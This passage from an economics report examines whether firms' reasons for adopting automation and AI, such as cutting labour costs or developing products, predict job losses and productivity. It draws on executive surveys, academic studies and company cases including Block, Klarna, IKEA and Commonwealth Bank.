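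After their firm automated, workers who had been there for some years became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost about 9 per cent of one year's earnings because they spent more time without work, while their daily pay hardly changed. The losses were larger for older workers. Bessen and colleagues found no such losses after firms invested heavily in computers, which suggests that automation caused the losses, rather than large investment in general.

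The Finnish grants had much milder effects on existing employees. In the 2025 version, Hirvonen and colleagues report that these workers were about 0.5 per cent more likely to be employed at all, but less likely to stay at the firm that won the grant, by about the same amount. Their income rose by €500 around the time of the application. The studies needn't contradict each other, because the Dutch firms were paying specifically for automation and came from almost every private industry, while the Finnish ones were mostly small manufacturers that wanted to expand.

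The Dutch records don't include the firms' reasons for automating. If asked, many of the managers might have said they wanted better quality or faster service, as managers did in the American survey, but their employees would still have lost the same income. Stated motives are therefore a risky guide to what will happen to current staff, even where they give some indication of what will happen to total employment.

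### Why both accounts can be true

A factory can buy a robot both because wages have risen and because it wants better quality. Suppose a robot costs €60,000 a year and does the work of one and a half people who cost €30,000 a year each, saving €45,000. Its welds are also more even, and customers will pay €10,000 a year more in total for them. The robot is worth €55,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the factory doesn't buy it. If wages rise by 15 per cent, the labour saving grows to €51,750 and the robot is worth €61,750, so the factory buys it.

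An economist with wage data would correctly say that the wage rise caused the purchase. The manager could also truthfully say in a survey that she bought the robot for the quality of its welds, because the labour saving alone would not have covered the cost. The economist's answer explains why the factory bought a robot this year and not last year. The manager's answer better explains why her factory bought one but a neighbour did not, when both pay the same wages but the neighbour's customers don't care about even welds.

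In this example, a manager who considers only the wage bill values the robot at €51,750 and turns it down, so he keeps the welders whom the quality-minded manager replaces. If such cases are common, the cost-cutting view could even delay automation. The delay would mainly affect machines that also improve quality, since a robot that saved €70,000 in wages would appeal to both managers.

The two managers would therefore be easiest to tell apart just after a moderate wage rise, when some machines become worth buying only if the manager counts the gain in quality. To test this, a researcher could ask managers how they value quality and labour costs before a government announces a higher minimum wage, then record which factories buy machines and which workers they keep. The Canadian survey included suitable questions and the Chinese study covered minimum-wage increases, but neither did both.

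## Does a firm's reason for using AI predict what happens to its jobs?

Finnish manufacturers wrote down their aims before they bought their machines, but too few lacked a product aim to allow a good comparison with those that had one. Baslandze and colleagues tested the question more directly for AI by checking whether financial executives' motives for investing in it were related to the job changes they expected.

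### The executives and their reasons

Of the 734 finance executives, 602 belong to a panel that Duke University and the Federal Reserve banks of Richmond and Atlanta survey every quarter. These 602 answered between 11 November and 8 December 2025. The researchers found the other 132 through a finance executives' association, the Nasdaq exchange and Duke's alumni network, and surveyed them by mid-January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million.

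Slightly under 60 per cent of the firms had spent money on AI in the previous 12 months. Their executives rated nine possible reasons from 0 to 4, and *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives the average ratings. Production efficiency had the highest, at 2.9. Better decision-making and higher labour productivity each averaged 2.7, serving customers 2.4, and new or better products 2.3. Cutting labour costs averaged 2.0, which means "moderately important" on this scale. It averaged 2.3 among firms with 500 or more employees and 1.9 among smaller ones.

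These averages probably understate how many firms want to do the same work with fewer people. The questionnaire listed automating internal processes as an example of production efficiency, so an executive who bought software to replace invoice clerks could honestly rate production efficiency 4 and labour costs 2.

### Reasons and job forecasts

The executives also estimated how AI had changed total employment at their firm over the past year and how it would change it over the next. Baslandze and colleagues related these estimates to the reasons with a regression:

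Change in jobs due to AI = a + b₁·R₁ + b₂·R₂ + … + b₈·R₈ + sector + error

Each R is 1 if the executive rated that reason very or extremely important, and 0 otherwise. A negative b means firms with that reason expect fewer jobs than firms without it that are in the same broad sector and have the same other reasons. The regression leaves out labour productivity, the ninth reason. Baslandze and colleagues ran similar regressions for revenue and for the share of staff in routine clerical jobs.

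| Reason rated very or extremely important | Revenue, 2026 | Jobs, 2025 | Jobs, 2026 | Clerical share of staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut labour costs** | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.0* | −0.8 |
| **Production efficiency** | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.6* | −1.5* |
| **Cut other costs** | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| **Better decisions and management** | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| **New or better products** | +1.2* | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
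| **Reach or serve customers** | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| **Upgrade equipment and systems** | +1.0* | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| **Develop workers' skills** | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −1.2* |

Figures are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The appendix gives revenue as a fraction and jobs in percentage points, so 0.012 for revenue means 1.2 points, while −1.014 for jobs means about −1 point. The study's separate results for revenue per worker confirm this. Firms that stress new products expect 1.2 points more revenue and 0.1 points more jobs, which implies about 1.1 points more revenue per worker, close to the separate estimate of 1.2.

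Firms that bought AI to cut labour costs expect it to leave them with about 1 per cent fewer jobs in 2026 than otherwise similar firms, or ten fewer at a company with 1,000 employees. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Firms that stress production efficiency expect a loss of 0.6 points. Firms that stress new products expect more revenue and no loss of jobs, and the estimate makes an expected loss of more than half a point unlikely. These differences are consistent with a firm's reason for buying AI affecting what it does with the technology.

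The executives chose their job forecasts from ranges such as "little to no change" or a fall of 1 to 5 per cent, which the researchers counted as 0 and −3 per cent. A one-point gap between firms with the labour-cost reason and other firms would arise if about 34 more in every 100 firms with that reason chose a fall of 1 to 5 per cent instead of "little to no change", and the two groups' answers were otherwise the same. The ranges also hide small cuts at big firms. A company with 20,000 employees that planned to remove 100 jobs because of AI would probably report little or no change.

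A firm can have several of these reasons. According to the table, a firm that stresses both labour costs and efficiency expects 1.6 points fewer jobs, while one that stresses labour costs and new products expects 0.9 points fewer. But the regression only adds the separate effects together, so it can't show whether a firm that wants both cheaper labour and better products behaves differently from that sum. It would be most useful to know which view guides the decision in these firms.

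The difference was much smaller in 2025, when firms with the labour-cost reason reported only 0.1 points fewer jobs because of AI, with a margin of error from 0.6 fewer to 0.4 more. Perhaps they had not yet bought enough AI to replace anyone. The median firm, counting those that bought none, spent $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. The 2025 results also fit another explanation, that people who hope to save on labour overestimate how soon software will let them do it.

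Serving customers was the only reason for using AI that was associated with fewer jobs in 2025, and the association was only weakly significant. Among eight reasons, about one would reach that level of significance by chance.

Surprisingly, using AI for production efficiency is associated with a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the clerical share of staff, while using it to reduce labour costs is associated with a smaller fall that could be due to chance. A union that represents clerks might therefore learn more from a company's talk of efficiency than from its talk of labour costs. Firms that want to develop workers' skills also expect a smaller share of clerks, but no overall loss of jobs. They could do this by retraining their clerks for other work or by replacing them with people who already have the skills.

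### Does the forecast just repeat the reason?

The same executive gave the reason and the forecast in one questionnaire, so the test has a mild form of the circularity problem. It is only mild because a firm can cut labour costs without cutting jobs, for instance by reducing overtime, hiring cheaper staff or using fewer contractors. A call centre could also save money by using AI to shorten its agents' training. The regression suggests that executives who want to save on labour expect to do so at least partly through fewer jobs, which is informative but not very surprising.

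The reasons and sectors together explain about 6 per cent of the variation in the job forecasts for 2026. Even this overstates their explanatory power, because eight reasons and three sector differences unrelated to jobs would explain about 3 per cent by chance in a sample of 380 firms. Using the regression to guess an individual executive's forecast would reduce the typical error by about 3 per cent at best. The average gap between cost-cutters and other firms can still be real, but other factors account for most of the differences between firms' forecasts.

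Firm size probably explains part of the gap that seems to come from the labour-cost reason. Large firms both rate labour costs higher as a reason for investing in AI and expect more job losses, and the regression doesn't adjust for size. Among firms that invest in AI, one with ten times as many employees expects about 0.7 points fewer jobs. Size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because firms with the labour-cost reason would have to be about 30 times as large as the others for size alone to produce a difference of one point.

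The kind of work a firm does may matter more. The executives described in their own words which roles AI had replaced or enhanced, or would in future. For office and administrative support, which includes customer-service representatives, Baslandze and colleagues counted twice as many mentions of replacement as of enhancement. For sales jobs, enhancement was mentioned over three times as often as replacement. A company where half the staff do clerical work therefore has more jobs that software can take over, so its finance chief might stress labour costs and forecast cuts whichever view of management she held. As at Cabot Bank, the tasks could explain what looks like a manager's choice. Adjusting for four broad sectors is too crude to rule this out.

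Firms' uses of AI fit the 2025 job figures better than their reasons for using it do. Half of the executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles, while 44 per cent described some replacement. For each additional occupation in which a firm described replacement, it reported about 0.3 points fewer jobs in 2025 and expected 0.4 points fewer in 2026. Both results are clearly significant. But the question included roles that AI had already replaced, so the answers partly describe past job losses rather than predict them.

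Baslandze and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that the panel has predicted other things well. They compared what executives expected for revenue, prices, wages and unit costs from 2022 to 2025 with what the same firms later reported, and the industry averages matched closely. The comparison did not include employment. Predicting next year's wages is also easier than predicting how many jobs AI in particular will remove, because a firm with fewer clerks in December may not know how many it would have had without the software.

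Researchers should soon be able to run a better test, because many of the same executives answer the survey again in later quarters. They could match the reasons executives gave in late 2025 with their firms' headcount a year later. If firms that stressed labour costs had shrunk more than firms of similar size with similar tasks, wages and demand, the result could no longer be explained by executives giving consistent answers within one questionnaire. Researchers would still be uncertain how much of the difference came from AI.

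### Revenue per worker

Baslandze and colleagues also asked which reasons went with productivity gains. They calculated each firm's gain from its own estimates:

Productivity gain from AI = change in revenue due to AI − change in jobs due to AI

The gains expected for 2026 depend on how much weight each firm gets. The middle column of the table below adjusts the sample to match the mix of American firms by sector and size, and the right-hand column also gives more weight to firms with more employees.

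| Reason rated very or extremely important | All firms count equally | Matched to American firms | Also weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut labour costs** | +0.4 | +0.7 | +2.2* |
| **Production efficiency** | +1.0* | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| **New or better products** | +1.2* | +1.4* | +2.6* |
| **Reach or serve customers** | +1.1* | +1.9* | −0.6 |
| **Develop workers' skills** | −0.6 | −2.8* | −2.1* |

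The link between new products and higher productivity holds in all three columns, which supports the researchers' conclusion that innovation is an important source of the gains. Serving customers, their other main reason for the gains, is no longer linked to higher productivity when large firms are given more weight, so it seems to matter mostly at smaller firms.

When firms are weighted by employment, cutting labour costs is associated with a productivity gain of 2.2 points, almost as large as the gain for new products. The equally weighted results suggest that labour-cost cutting has little to do with productivity. That may be true of the typical firm but not of the typical worker's employer, because most people in the survey's firms work for the large ones. The employment-weighted results depend more heavily on a small number of companies, and the margin of error for the labour-cost result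 runs from 0.2 to 4.2 points.

The researchers calculate productivity as revenue per worker, which also favours firms that cut jobs. If a firm's revenue stays the same and it employs 2 per cent fewer people, its revenue per worker rises by about 2 per cent. In the equally weighted results, fewer workers account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point gain for production efficiency, while the gain for new products comes almost entirely from revenue. Baslandze and colleagues report job effects only with all firms weighted equally, so we can't tell whether the large cost-cutting firms expect to sell more or only to employ fewer people.

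In 2025, firms that stressed new products had already gained an estimated 0.7 points of revenue from AI. Executives' reports for the past year therefore fit the product reason but not the labour-cost reason. This may be because AI can help a firm sell more before it can replace whole jobs, or because executives at growing firms credit AI with sales they would have made anyway. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to separate AI's effect from those other sales, but it is hard to know how well they could.

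The negative figures for workers' skills don't prove that training is a mistake, because staff on a course aren't serving customers and the firm may have to wait years for the benefit. But a manager judged on next year's revenue per worker would have a reason to avoid training even if she believed in it.

### AI and new products before chatbots

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson studied around 2,000 companies from 2010 to 2018, before today's AI tools. They measured each company's investment in AI by using CVs to count its employees with AI skills. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and stock-market value. According to Schatsky's summary, the growth seemed to come from new and additional products rather than lower costs.

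The study didn't depend on anyone reporting a motive or a forecast, so it avoids the main weakness of the executives' survey. But growing companies can afford more data scientists, which could produce the same pattern. To address this, Babina and her co-authors used differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where companies usually recruited, and the results held.

But the companies of the 2010s mostly had to build their own AI. A shop that hired specialists to predict what each customer would buy was probably planning to offer something new, because such a team was an expensive way to save on clerks. A firm today can pay for a subscription and have software sort invoices the same week. That ease of automating office work is one reason to doubt that the pattern from the 2010s also applies to generative AI. Schatsky sees no reason to doubt it, and the results for new products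 in the executives' survey give him some support.

Babina and her co-authors also observed what companies produced, not what their managers had intended. A company might have hired data scientists to reduce waste and found a new product by accident. So their study is good evidence that AI can add jobs through new products, but it can't show whether managers' aims predicted which companies added jobs this way.

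### Most uses serve several aims

Schatsky's interviews suggest why a single reason may predict so little. Of the 22 uses of generative AI they covered, 20 reduced the labour needed for a task, 14 made a process faster, nine improved quality, and eight helped the firm handle more work without adding staff in proportion. At least 12 uses therefore both reduced labour and sped up a process.

As in the call-centre example, a company can save labour on a task without cutting its wage bill. This helps explain why nearly all of his cases saved labour even though the finance chiefs in the survey rated lower labour costs as only moderately important. At Navan, a company that manages business travel, AI coding tools cut the estimated effort for some programming tasks by as much as two-thirds. An executive there could describe the tools as faster, cheaper or better for customers, and all three might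 be true, but a programmer couldn't tell from any of these descriptions whether Navan planned to write more software or employ fewer people to write it.

Schatsky drew these executives from his own professional network, and people may be more willing to tell an acquaintance about faster service than about planned job cuts. The cases are better evidence that aims overlap than of how common each aim is.

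In McKinsey's November 2025 survey, 80 per cent of respondents said efficiency was an objective of their company's AI work, and the companies that got the most value from AI often had growth or innovation as an additional objective. Because so many respondents chose efficiency, that answer doesn't help distinguish firms that will cut jobs from firms that won't. A growth or innovation objective might be more informative, but companies that are already doing well may find it easier to think about growth.

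In the same survey, more respondents expected staff cuts than reported them. According to Schatsky, between 12 and 22 per cent, depending on the department, said their company had reduced staff where it used AI, while between 25 and 39 per cent expected reductions there in the coming year. Some of these companies may have been preparing to cut staff, but the forecasts would be accurate only if cuts became roughly twice as common within a year.

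### Forecasts from 6,000 executives

In a larger survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their firms, but not about their reasons for using it. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Over 90 per cent reported no effect on employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to lower employment by 0.7 per cent in the next three.

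The American executives expected a fall of 1.2 per cent over three years, or about 0.4 per cent a year. This is close to the estimate by Baslandze and colleagues that AI will reduce American employment by slightly under 0.4 per cent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. They had earlier reported, in the March draft of their paper, little evidence of any overall decline. Because two separate groups of executives agree, it is less likely that either estimate is a fluke, although both groups could share mistaken beliefs about AI.

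Yotzov and colleagues did not ask about motives, but they found that job forecasts varied with firm size, workforce growth and country. Among the British firms, larger ones expected more job losses, while those whose workforce had been growing expected fewer. British executives expected jobs to fall by 1.4 per cent, but in Australia as many expected AI to add jobs as expected it to remove them. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labour laws might explain why German and Australian firms expected smaller changes. A fair test of motives would therefore have to control for country, size and growth.

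Forecasts also differ between employees and executives. About 3,000 American workers answered the same questions, and on average they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent, 1.7 points more than American executives expected over the same three years. Executives know more about their firms' plans, so their forecasts deserve more weight, but they may also have heard more sales pitches from software companies.

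Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected headcount to fall how it would happen. They expected about two-thirds of the fall to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. A manager who wants to protect her current staff could therefore report the same fall as one who regards them as a cost. Most of the loss would fall on people who are never offered a job, and surveys of employees don't include them.

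Forecasts can also change quickly. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to lower employment by 0.8 per cent over three years. By the end of the year, the forecast had risen to 1.4 per cent. This change of 0.6 percentage points is as large as the gap Baslandze and colleagues found between firms that stress production efficiency and firms that don't.

### What firms reported later in 2026

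The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in and around New York every August, which gives a rough check on whether expected job cuts happen. Fortune (2025) reported what service firms using AI expected in August 2025, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) gave the results of the next survey.

| Change because of AI | Expected in August 2025 for the next six months | Reported in August 2026 for the past six months |
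|---|---|---|
| **Lay off workers** | 13% | 4% |
| **Hire fewer workers** | 23% | 15% |
| **Hire more workers** | 12% | 13% |
| **Retrain workers** | 47% | Just over a third |

The two survey periods don't overlap, so some firms may have made their layoffs in the winter between them. The share of service firms using AI also rose from 40 per cent in 2025 to 61 per cent in 2026, and the new users may have had less time to cut jobs. But this growth explains only part of the difference between planned and reported layoffs. Among all service firms, about 5 per cent had planned layoffs and between 2 and 3 per cent later reported them.

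If the finance chiefs who stressed labour costs overestimated their cuts to the same extent, the real gap in 2026 will be well below one point. It may be easier to find in hiring than in layoffs. About 9 per cent of all service firms expected to hire fewer people in 2025, and about the same share reported doing so in 2026.

In a later round of the finance chiefs' survey, in early 2026, about a quarter of the firms investing in equipment did so at least partly to rely less on labour, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). The main reasons were replacing old equipment and adding capacity. These answers cover every kind of equipment, so they can't show how firms used AI.

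By early June, more firms were laying people off. The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of the firms that were cutting staff or leaving jobs unfilled did so because they were unsure about demand. The median firm in the survey still expected its full-time workforce to grow by 1.7 per cent in 2026. A firm could therefore expect AI to remove 1 per cent of its jobs and still grow overall, and a firm with no wish to save labour could shrink because its customers stopped ordering.

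AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have improved greatly since the finance chiefs gave their reasons. An executive who wanted to save on labour in 2025 may have had only a tool that drafted emails, and can now buy one that processes an invoice from start to finish. If weak technology held these firms back in 2025, their reasons should predict job losses better from now on. By August 2026, firms had still made little use of this opportunity. Liberty Street Economics reports that only 17 per cent of workers used AI at the typical New York service firm that had it.

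## Does using technology to cut staff pay worse, and would competition end the practice?

If firms that buy AI to save on labour earn less than firms that buy it to grow, they should eventually lose customers to their rivals. The manager who dismissed 20 call-centre agents would have to copy the one who kept all 100, or go out of business. The surviving firms would then all behave alike, so managers' views would predict very little.

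Milton Friedman made a general version of this argument in a 1953 essay on economic method. He thought economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers believed, because firms that did otherwise would not last. Applied to labour-saving technology, the argument has four premises:

1. Using technology to cut staff earns less than using it to make more or better products.
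2. The difference is large enough to affect a firm's fortunes.
3. Firms that earn less either change course or lose business to rivals.
4. This happens faster than new cost-cutters take charge elsewhere.

The argument could support either view. Where customers care only about price, the same process would remove managers who spend money on quality that nobody will pay for.

Even if cost-cutting does earn less, the loss may be too small for competition to end the practice. The cost-cutter in the earlier worked example gave up only 4 per cent of the possible profit, which a cheap lease or a good sales team could easily offset. The business managers studied by Acemoglu and colleagues slightly raised profits while holding down pay, so it is not obvious that competition would remove them either.

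### Returns to older technology

Most of the evidence that using technology for growth pays better comes from information technology (IT) that firms bought before today's AI. *Information Technology and Firm Profitability* (Mithas, Tafti and colleagues, 2012) used data on more than 400 large firms from 1998 to 2003. Among the 143 firms with data for all six years, each extra dollar of IT spending was associated with about $11 more in sales and $1.21 more in profit, with no measurable change in operating expenses.

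They also estimated that each extra dollar of sales came with about 4 cents of profit. Multiplying $11.15 by 0.04 gives 45 cents, so a little over a third of the $1.21 came through higher sales. Almost none came through lower operating expenses, and neither explains the rest.

This is weaker evidence against cost-cutting than it seems. Operating expenses in the data average only about an eighth of sales, so they must leave out most production costs, where a factory's savings on welders would probably appear. A firm that sells more with the same expenses has also lowered its cost per sale, as did the manager who kept all 100 agents and handled 5,000 calls.

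The estimates are also suspiciously large. A dollar of software rarely brings in $11 of sales, so successful firms were probably buying more IT. Mithas and colleagues tested for this by using each firm's IT spending the year before to predict its current spending. But spending hardly changed from year to year, so a firm that spent heavily because it was successful would have done so in both years.

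They also did not record why the firms wanted the technology. *How Information Technology Strategy and Investments Influence Firm Performance* (Mithas and Rust, 2016) came closer by sorting more than 300 American firms according to whether their IT strategy stressed revenue, lower costs or both. At the average level of IT spending, firms that stressed both had a higher market value than the others, but similar profits. As IT spending rose, profits rose more at these firms than at those with a single aim.

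Cost-cutters were therefore not clearly less profitable at ordinary levels of spending. These results suggest that competition, if it favours any managers, would favour those who pursue both aims, especially in firms that buy a lot of technology. That fits Lazonick's theory, in which lower cost and higher quality are part of the same strategy.

### Returns to cutting staff with AI

Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80 per cent reported reducing their workforce. The rate was nearly the same at companies with higher returns from the technology as at those with modest or negative returns.

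Gartner concluded that layoffs "do not create return", but its results would equally support the conclusion that layoffs do not reduce it. If firms that cut jobs earn the same returns as firms that don't, competition will not drive out either group. The survey could also have missed a real difference, because if the high-return and low-return groups were equally large, their rates of job cuts could differ by about eight percentage points through chance alone. In addition, the executives judged their own returns, and Gartner sells advice to companies that want to improve theirs.

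Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh argues in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that AI layoffs defeat their own purpose. He and his colleagues studied American public companies over five years, searching millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, for comments about AI. These comments were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and the harshest were about job security. When a company announced layoffs because of AI, its employees' sentiment towards AI fell sharply. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive.

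The researchers also scored how executives talked about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The executives were consistently optimistic, and their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. This may be partly because their optimism varied so little. Executives can also be optimistic because they expect AI to replace clerks or because they expect it to improve a product, so their view of management can't be inferred from their tone.

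Ma's explanation, that frightened employees don't use AI well, is plausible, but his article reports separately that layoffs worsen sentiment and that better sentiment goes with higher productivity. He does not compare the later productivity of companies that cut staff with that of similar companies that didn't, and he gives no effect sizes. Employees at a badly run company may dislike its AI tools because the tools are bad, in which case poor management would explain both the poor sentiment and the low productivity.

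There is better evidence that fear of losing their jobs affects employees. Gallup surveyed the same workers repeatedly. When they thought their jobs were at least somewhat likely to be eliminated, their engagement at work was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they had no such concern, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. These figures compare each worker's answers over time, so they can't merely reflect a tendency for pessimistic people to be both more worried and less engaged. But 0.20 standard deviations is a modest drop, and saving a fifth of the wage bill would probably outweigh it.

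### Why firms in trouble distort the comparison

A firm that is losing money is more likely to cut staff, and would probably have had poor results even without the cuts. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year at 100 healthy firms and not at all at 100 struggling ones. Twenty of the healthy firms and 80 of the struggling ones cut staff, and the cuts have no effect on profits. Average profit growth will be 2 per cent among the firms that cut and 8 per cent among those that didn't. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that layoffs reduce profit growth by six percentage points.

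Companies that cut staff may already be weaker than their competitors. Goldman Sachs found that companies announcing layoffs had weaker profit growth than others in their industry, and that their debt and interest costs were growing faster, according to a summary by Particle News. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large companies that had adopted more AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee, possibly because AI also appeals more to companies whose employees are less productive to begin with.

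The same bias makes growth uses of technology look better than they are, because a company with rising sales has both the money to develop new products and a reason to keep its staff. A researcher should at least compare firms whose revenue was moving in the same direction before the cuts. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) separates firms this way in studying how managers expect AI to affect their hiring. Ideally, something unrelated to a firm's financial health would decide which firms cut staff. Missed deadlines and exhausted budgets helped to decide which Finnish manufacturers got grants, but no study of AI layoffs has found anything comparable.

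### Four companies

Single companies can't settle whether cost-cutting pays, but they do show what happens after the announcement.

**Block**, the company behind Cash App and the Square card reader, had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Jack Dorsey admitted that its workforce had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,900 jobs in two rounds by March 2025. In February 2026 Dorsey said Block would shrink from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000. "We're not making this decision because we're in trouble," he wrote, arguing that AI tools let smaller teams do more. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that he wanted a single large cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. On 4 November the company told more employees, including some in customer service and risk operations, that it was eliminating their roles.

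Block's results since then have been good. Its adjusted operating income rose to $923 million in the third quarter, from $480 million a year earlier (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). It spent 11 per cent less on product development (商傳媒, 2026, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*), though Dorsey had said in August that it was developing and shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

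Most of the rise in Block's operating income came from higher gross profit rather than from the layoffs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending, as new consumer loans grew by 40 per cent. Block's gross profit rose by about $580 million and its losses on loans and payments by about $240 million. The difference of $340 million covers roughly three-quarters of the increase in operating income. Lower staff costs may account for the rest, or for more than that if Block spent part of the savings elsewhere. It will not be clear whether a company with far fewer people can manage a fast-growing loan book until more of those loans fall due.

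Block is also hard to classify. Its headcount suggests it is a cost-cutter, but Dorsey talks mostly about new products, and the company expected to earn its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. Most of those agents worked for outside contractors, so they were not counted in Klarna's headcount. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

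Klarna kept the assistant after what many commentators described as a reversal. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's own workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mainly because it did not replace people who left, while average pay per employee had risen by some 60 per cent. Part of that rise probably reflects a change in who worked there, but the remaining staff seem to have shared in the savings. Klarna had still made a net loss in its latest quarter, so lower labour costs had not yet made it reliably profitable.

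Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, introduced a chatbot called Billie in 2021. By mid-2023 Billie had handled 47 per cent of customer enquiries to Ingka's call centres, and Ingka had trained 8,500 call-centre workers to do other work, such as advising customers on interior design by phone and video. Ingka's remote design service took in €1.3 billion in the year to August 2022, about 3 per cent of total sales.

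This is the clearest example of the second call-centre manager's choice. However, some of those customers would have bought the same kitchen in a store, so the extra sales must be lower than €1.3 billion. Ingka's total revenue and profit then fell in the 2024 financial year, after it cut prices. It would be wrong to blame the retraining for that fall, as it would be to credit Block's layoffs with the growth in its lending.

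In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal. It said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank admitted its assessment had been wrong, apologised and let the employees keep their jobs.

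Rivals played no visible part in this correction. The union noticed the mistake because its members were answering the calls, and it could take the bank to a tribunal. A firm without a union might have paid for overtime for months before anyone asked why. Other employers also rehire, though how many is unclear. Enterprise DNA (2026), which sells AI training, cites the recruiter Robert Half's figure that nearly 29 per cent of companies that cut staff for AI had reopened the same roles. Gartner's later survey of customer-service leaders implies a proportion of about a third.

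### Did AI cause the layoffs?

Schatsky reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 55,000 layoffs that American employers attributed to AI in 2025, or 5 per cent of the layoffs it tracked. In early 2026 the share rose to 8 per cent, with 12,304 such layoffs by the end of February. Block's 4,000 layoffs would be about a third of that total if Challenger included them.

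These numbers are small next to ordinary turnover. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the 55,000 for all of 2025 equals roughly one average day of layoffs and dismissals. The share attributed to AI also varies with the layoffs examined. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman attributed to AI just over 15 per cent of the layoffs that large companies discussed with their third-quarter results in 2025. Goldman found no connection between exposure to AI and job losses across the economy, although companies that had discussed AI in relation to their workforce had cut job openings more sharply.

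Companies probably exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Most of the layoffs Challenger attributed to AI in 2025 were in technology, where many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Investors would presumably rather hear about AI than about over-hiring. Some chief executives also link layoffs to AI because they expect this to push the remaining staff to adopt it (Fortune, 2026). Hans De Witte, a work psychologist at KU Leuven, told the magazine that insecurity does the opposite and lowers performance.

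Block's explanation for its 4,000 layoffs has changed. In February Dorsey stressed AI tools. By December he was blaming a chain of command that slowed down information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). The two reasons are compatible, because software can pass on information that middle managers used to carry. But a company can also remove a layer of managers without AI, and many did so in the 1990s.

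Companies may also understate AI's role. In a November message to employees, Block mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. The counts miss jobs that companies leave empty when someone quits, and these account for most of the fall in Klarna's workforce.

AI can cause layoffs even when it hasn't taken over anyone's work. Ma found that some companies cut staff before they invested in AI, to free up money for it. Others, like Block, cut staff because they expected AI to take over work later. These layoffs depend heavily on what managers believe. Two companies with the same software and customers could make opposite choices because one chief executive expects more from next year's models. These layoffs are also the hardest to judge, because a cut that seems premature could turn out to be right if models improve. Researchers studying whether managers' views matter should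 therefore separate layoffs that came after a tool was introduced from those that came before.

### Why cost-cutting may last

In some markets, cutting staff is the better business decision, and competition would favour firms that do it. A company that answers questions about parcels may have no new service to sell, and a steelmaker's customers mostly want cheap steel.

Investors could sustain the practice elsewhere by rewarding layoffs, but the evidence that they do is mixed at best. Block's shares jumped when it announced its cuts. Across all the AI layoffs Ma studied, the average share-price reaction was close to zero, and Goldman found an average fall of about 2 per cent after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring. Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reports a CNBC count in which 13 of 23 companies that linked layoffs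 to AI were trading lower on 15 May than on the day of the announcement. That is barely more than half, and the count doesn't allow for how other shares moved. Still, a chief executive who holds a lot of stock may give more weight to Block's gain than to the other results.

The speed of the savings is probably a better explanation. By September, Block's February plan had cost $495 million in charges, and the company expected to save $800 million to $900 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the charges in about seven months. IKEA had to train thousands of people before it knew how many customers would pay for design advice. The harm from layoffs also comes later, as anxious employees lose interest or find other jobs, and the chief executive may have left by then.

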